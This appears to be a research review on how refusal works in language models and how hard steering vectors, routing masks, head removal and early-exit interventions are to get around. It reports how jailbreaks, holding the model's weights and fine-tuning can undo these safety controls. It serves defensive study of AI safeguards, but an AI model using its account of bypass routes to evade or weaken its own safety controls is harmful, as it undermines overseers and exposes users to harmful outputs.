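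The text of the reasoning affects whether a model refuses. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, generated five chains of reasoning for each of 1,946 prompts and five answers from each chain. In all four models they tested, answers from the same chain agreed much more than answers from different chains.

They then examined 32 prompts per model for which the outcome depended on the chain of reasoning. In a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined whether the model complied. For a request about identity theft, the model nearly always complied if its first sentence was about trying to work out how someone might do this, and always refused if that sentence was about someone asking how to do it. GPT-OSS-20B reached its decisions more gradually.

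For most requests, however, further reasoning changes little. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested four models on 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless prompts, and found that a probe could predict refusal fairly well from the activation at the first reasoning token. They also cut the reasoning off at different points, sampled eight answers from each and measured how much they disagreed:

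variation = 4q(1 − q)

where q is the share of refusals. The measure is 1 if half the answers are refusals and 0 if all eight agree. After only 20% of the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2, about what a 5% chance of the less common outcome would give.

Even when answers from one point in the reasoning agree, a later stop could still give a different result. Comparing no reasoning with full reasoning gives more direct evidence. The majority outcome was the same for 70 to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. When reasoning did change the outcome, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Phi-4 tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both. No model improved on both kinds of request, and forcing the models to reason past their natural stopping point didn't help either.

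A stopping rule could therefore make one model more cautious and another less so. The rule also has to insert the tokens that close the reasoning. Yin and colleagues found that refusal drops at those tokens, so stopping sooner might not avoid the drop.

Adding safety reminders to the reasoning mostly made models refuse more. Ri and colleagues tested a method that begins the reasoning with "Let's think about safety first". In Olmo-3-7B, harmful answers fell from 70.6% to 30.7%, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 21.2% to 49.1%.

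Li and Harris found larger changes in two systems that adjust the amount of reasoning to the question. On the StrongREJECT test, the rate of harmful answers rose from 38.7% to 89.8% with ARM and from 1.6% to 21.3% with Plan-and-Budget. Neither result isolates the effect of reasoning length, because ARM was compared with a base model that lacked its additional training, and Plan-and-Budget also changes how the model breaks down the question.

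Extra reasoning has a clearer benefit when the harm is hard to see. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested models on requests whose harmful aim they could discover only by combining information scattered through a long text. More reasoning effort made GPT-OSS-120B respond safely more often at every text length, though some responses were still unsafe. Judging by its reasoning, the model also seemed to recognise the harmful aim more often, but this evidence is only correlational.

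Additional reasoning may have helped so little with Ri and colleagues' prompts because they stated their requests more directly. A stopping rule tuned on mathematics could be most dangerous for requests scattered through the text, because the model might settle on a helpful answer before it has pieced together enough to recognise the harm.

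## Which kind of intervention is harder to get around?

A stopping rule can miss a request scattered through a long text without anyone intending it to. Safety controls also have to hold when someone is trying to defeat them, and how hard they are to defeat depends on what that person has access to. A chatbot's user can only write prompts, whereas someone who has downloaded an open model has its weights and can change any part of it. A control can also fail without an attacker, if a company later fine-tunes the model on data that reward the behaviour the control blocks.

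Even before any of this happens, the model's own later layers may undo part of an edit.

### How later layers make up for a missing part

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that removing an attention layer usually lowers the score of the right answer by less than the layer had added to it. If a layer adds 2 units, for example, removing it usually lowers the score by less than 2, even though later layers that relied on its output would be expected to contribute less too. The researchers gave a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced one layer's output with that layer's output on a different prompt, then measured what every later layer contributed to the model's top answer.

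Two changes restored much of the lost score, about 70% in the middle of the model. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the top answer's score, lowered it less. Google DeepMind had trained this model without dropout, so no parts were randomly disabled during training.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single heads, on ordinary text and in several model families. They measure it as

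self-repair = (change in the right answer's score) − (change in the head's own contribution)

If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The amount varied greatly between tokens, from hardly any repair to so much that removing the head made the right answer more likely.

Part of the repair, possibly 30%, doesn't require any other component to compensate. Before computing its final scores, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number, which increases the contribution of everything that remains. Suppose the right answer scores 10, the head contributes 0.5 points of that, and removing it lowers the divisor by 2%. The remaining 9.5 becomes about 9.7, so the score drops by 0.3 instead of 0.5.

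Neither study looked at refusal. But self-repair may explain some of the null results for refusal heads, and Frank saw one later head push harder toward refusal after he removed the gate. Self-repair would weaken edits to a single component, whether an attacker or an engineer makes them. An attacker who deletes one refusal head may find that the model still refuses, and an engineer who deletes a head that suppresses refusal may gain less than expected from the head's score.

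### Does self-repair blunt content edits too?

McGrath and colleagues left open whether models also compensate for a missing feature. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a related process that occurs even in unedited models. In five of the seven model families studied, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. The cosine similarity between the two layers' outputs averaged about −0.2, whereas it would be almost exactly zero for unrelated vectors with that many dimensions.

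The correction also adjusts when a layer's output changes. When the researchers doubled a layer's output in Llama-3.1-8B, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the output, the next layer sometimes wrote in the same direction as the missing output, partly replacing it.

The next layer corrects pushes along only some directions. If it responds to a push by adding λ times that push, the result is 1 + λ times the original push. Among the directions that made up most of a corrected layer's output, λ clustered around −1, which cancels the push completely, and around 0.5, which makes it 50% larger. Two steering vectors of the same length could therefore have very different effects. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that steering often needs extreme strengths because it has to overcome this correction, and that engineers could look for directions the next layer doesn't correct.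 They didn't test either idea or study mixture-of-experts models.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested through how many layers a steering vector has to remain in place to have an effect. The experiment involved adding the vector at its usual layer and subtracting it at a later one, while keeping everything the layers in between had computed. In all 14 cases, across a Qwen and a Llama model, the effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late, at around layers 18 to 25. The models had not quickly turned the vector into some other lasting change, so a component that cancelled it before then would probably have cancelled the behaviour as well. The tasks were about words, though, and refusal may work differently.

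Repeating a content edit at every layer is a good way to counter self-repair, and Arditi and colleagues did this with almost no loss of general ability. The nearest pathway equivalent is to remove many heads at once, which leaves fewer components to compensate but can substantially reduce general ability. The heads-only mask that Yu and colleagues trained lowered Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score by 10 points.

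### Models that recover partway through an answer

A model can also resist steering in the text it writes. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them toward irrelevant topics. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B had to explain how to calculate a probability while a vector pushed it toward body positions. It began to write about standing and sitting, broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!", and then gave a mostly sound explanation while the vector was still active.

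Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved in this way in 3.8% of its steered answers, and the smaller models did so in fewer than 1%. It never restarted in the unsteered control runs. Telling it to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic raised the rate to 14.8%.

The model may correct itself only because it reads its own off-topic words, without detecting the vector. An unsteered copy given the same off-topic opening corrected itself more often than the steered model did. It is less clear why the steered model stays on topic afterwards. With the vector still on, continuations scored 8.7 out of 100 with no helpful text before them, 30.4 after an on-topic passage of matched length, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. Recent on-topic text therefore accounts for only about half of the improvement.

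This resistance could protect a model from hostile steering or interfere with steering meant to make it safer. McKenzie and colleagues didn't test vectors for refusal or honesty, or edits to attention heads. A nonsensical digression about body positions is much easier to notice than an unwarranted refusal, so models could resist safety steering far less often.

A model can detect a steering vector without resisting it. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report when someone had added a vector and what concept it stood for. The best model caught 95.5% of vectors for concepts it hadn't seen in training, with no false alarms. But all five of the models they tested for resistance became easier to steer toward wrong answers, by 4 to 25 percentage points. Part of the increase came from the trained models staying fluent under strong steering, where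 the originals had produced gibberish. Even without steering, the training damaged safety, raising Qwen2.5-32B's compliance with harmful requests from 1% to 23%.

### A user who can only write prompts

Most people who attack a model can only control the prompt. Goyal and Daumé provide the best evidence of how a content edit can fail against them. Their vectors for reducing over-refusal made models easier to jailbreak, even though they had included refusals of truly harmful requests among the examples to preserve those refusals. To test jailbreaking, they combined each of 25 jailbreak prompts with each of 100 harmful requests, for a total of 2,500 attempts.

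The table shows results for difference-in-means steering, before and after. The first column of figures is the percentage of alarming but harmless requests that the model answered, and the other two are safety scores out of 100, based on Llama Guard 2's judgements.

| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safety, plain harmful requests | Safety, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84 → 92 | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 |
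| Qwen2.5-7B | 84 → 94 | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68 → 100 | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63 → 81 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 |

Another of their methods removes from the over-refusal vector any component along the direction for justified refusals. This reduced the damage but still led to a loss of 9 to 25 points under jailbreaks.

Goyal and Daumé's explanation is that a jailbreak makes a harmful request resemble a harmless one in the model's activations as well as in its wording. In Qwen, the activations for disguised requests lay close to those for harmless ones, so a vector that pushes harmless requests toward compliance also pushes disguised ones toward it. The study doesn't show that steering *toward* refusal makes jailbreaks easier. But a trigger that uses the same activations to decide when to add a refusal vector would have to tell disguised requests from harmless ones despite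 this overlap.

Pathway interventions seem harder to get around than conditional steering vectors, but this is because of when the edit applies, not what kind of edit it is. A conditional steering vector fails if the model doesn't recognise the harm, whereas a deleted head stays deleted and a forced expert still runs, whatever the prompt contains. A refusal vector added to every prompt doesn't depend on recognition either, but it also makes the model refuse harmless requests, such as discussing yoga. Engineers can apply either kind of edit to every prompt, and either can then harm ordinary use.

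Pathway interventions also depend more on content than the argument implies. Routers and attention heads both read the residual stream, and Frank's gate head lost most of its signal when he changed the wording of the input. A routing mask can fail for the same reason. Suppose the model runs only the highest-scoring expert, and a mask adds 1 to the score of an expert that helps the model refuse. On a plain harmful request, this refusal expert scores 2 and another expert scores 2.5, so the mask raises the refusal expert to 3 and it runs. If disguising the request lowers the refusal expert's score to 1, the mask raises it only to 2, and the other expert, still at 2.5, runs instead. Forcing the refusal expert to run would fix the selection, but it would still receive a vector in which the harm is hard to detect.

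Engineers often use content to choose the components, too. Yin and colleagues used a probe trained on refusals of plain harmful requests and on ordinary chat to find the heads that suppress refusal. If the probe is inaccurate on some kind of request, it may also identify the wrong heads. Their results do offer some support for early exit, a different pathway intervention. Cutting the reasoning short made the drop in refusal smaller and refusals more frequent, so early exit may help in models with this fault.

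The strongest direct evidence for a pathway defence is still the test by te Lintelo and colleagues, in which the routing mask held up fairly well against an attacker who knew about it. None of the steering studies described so far tested a steering vector against an attacker with the same knowledge, so the two kinds of intervention can't be compared fairly.

Content edits may benefit more from reading the answer as the model writes it. *REINS* (2026) notes that a role or format can hide a prompt's aim, while the first words of the reply show where the reply is heading. Its defence suppresses the sparse-autoencoder features associated with a harmful continuation and boosts a fixed set of refusal features over the first few positions. It needs both because weakening the harmful continuation doesn't guarantee a coherent refusal. The approach fits Chua and colleagues' finding that the harmfulness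 signal returns during the answer. By contrast, te Lintelo and colleagues gained nothing from applying their mask to the answer as well as the prompt.

### Someone who holds the weights

People who run their own copy of a model can leave out any intervention that works at inference time. A steering vector and a routing mask are both extra instructions to the software, so neither offers protection here. Engineers can build some edits into the weights, for example by removing a direction or setting a head's output matrix to zero. But whoever holds the weights can change them again, and deliberate fine-tuning can strip out a model's safety training altogether, as Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*

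An edit could still be useful if it blocked every route to the behaviour, since the only way around it would then be to undo it. One popular type of content edit doesn't do this. Cui, Shen and Yang (2026), in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, found that holding a model's sparse-autoencoder refusal features on did not reliably stop it from answering harmful requests. Their two test sets had only 24 and 43 suitable prompts, and many of the answers differed from those of the undefended model, so some may have been useless. Still, the result indicates that a feature can influence refusal without being the only thing that refusal depends on.

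The same is probably true of experts and heads. None of the studies covered here checked whether harmful answers can return while a routing mask or head removal stays in place, but self-repair shows that models often have other routes to the same output. Knowing which components matter also helps an attacker, as SteerMoE's larger effect in the unsafe direction showed. Against an attacker who has the weights, training refusal into many components looks more promising than either kind of edit, because the attacker then has to make more changes.

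### Training that works against the edit

Companies routinely fine-tune models for new tasks, and some of the new data may contradict an earlier edit. Glass and colleagues tested how further training affects a content edit built into the weights. They weakened or removed the refusal direction in five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, then trained them further in two ways. One was supervised fine-tuning on example answers, about 0.1% of which were refusals. The other was reinforcement learning, in which a reward model gave low scores to harmful answers. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests refused at each stage.

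| Model | Original | After the edit | Then example answers | Then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97 | 8 | 63 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96 | 1 | 51 | 1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98 | 4 | 45 | 3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99 | 12 | 86 | 14 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60 | 4 | 62 | 10 |

To compare models, they calculated the share of the edit's effect that survived:

share kept = (original rate − rate after training) / (original rate − rate after the edit)

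For Llama-3.1-8B and example answers, this is (96 − 51) / (96 − 1), or 47%. The average over the five models was 31% for example answers and 98% for reinforcement learning. SOLAR appears to have lost the whole effect, but an unedited SOLAR refused 79% of requests after the same training, so the edit probably still had some effect.

Surprisingly, training had reversed less than 1% of the edit to the weights in every run, even where refusal had largely returned. The models had apparently begun to refuse by some route that didn't need the deleted direction, though Glass and colleagues did not trace it. Engineers who check that an edit is still present therefore learn little about whether it still works, so they have to measure the behaviour again.

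They attribute the losses to how strongly the data opposed the edit. A second edit, which made answers shorter, kept 73% of its effect on average after training on example answers that contained little to contradict brevity. That average fits their explanation, but two of the five models lost most of the effect, so the data can't be the only cause. The two kinds of training also used different data and settings, so the results don't show that reinforcement learning generally weakens edits less.

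In these experiments, the edit removed refusal and training restored it, which is good for safety. A developer would worry about the reverse, where an edit strengthens refusal and later training rewards compliance. The models could already refuse, which probably made refusal easy to restore. They can comply at least as well, so training may restore compliance just as easily.

Training can also weaken a steering vector that is applied while the model learns. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) reports that a steering vector had less effect on a model after preference training if the researchers had applied it during that training. Recomputing the vector from the trained model restored only part of the lost effect. One likely reason is that canceling the vector lowers the training loss when the data favor the opposite of what the vector promotes.

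Herbster and colleagues' honesty vector, by contrast, still worked on a copy of the model that had become misaligned. The vector had not been applied during that copy's training, so training did not push the model to counteract it. This supports Glass and colleagues' advice to steer at inference time where possible and recompute the vector after each round of training. That only helps if the company runs the model itself, since anyone else running it can leave the vector out.

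The corresponding experiments don't seem to exist for pathway interventions, but related evidence suggests these interventions would have similar trouble. Huang and colleagues switched off heads during training so that other heads would learn to refuse, and training that rewarded compliance could similarly teach other heads to comply. Liang and colleagues found that fine-tuning a mixture-of-experts model can change where the router sends a prompt, so a mask tuned beforehand might act on choices the router no longer makes.

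A direct comparison would be fairly simple. Researchers could add a steering vector to one copy of a mixture-of-experts model and a routing mask to another, adjust them to block the same share of jailbreaks, and fine-tune both copies on the same data with the edits on. They would then measure how often each copy refused jailbreaks with its edit on and off. Fine-tuning would have bypassed the edit if the copy complied with jailbreaks while the edit was on. If the copy still refused them with the edit off, fine-tuning had moved the safe behaviour into the weights.
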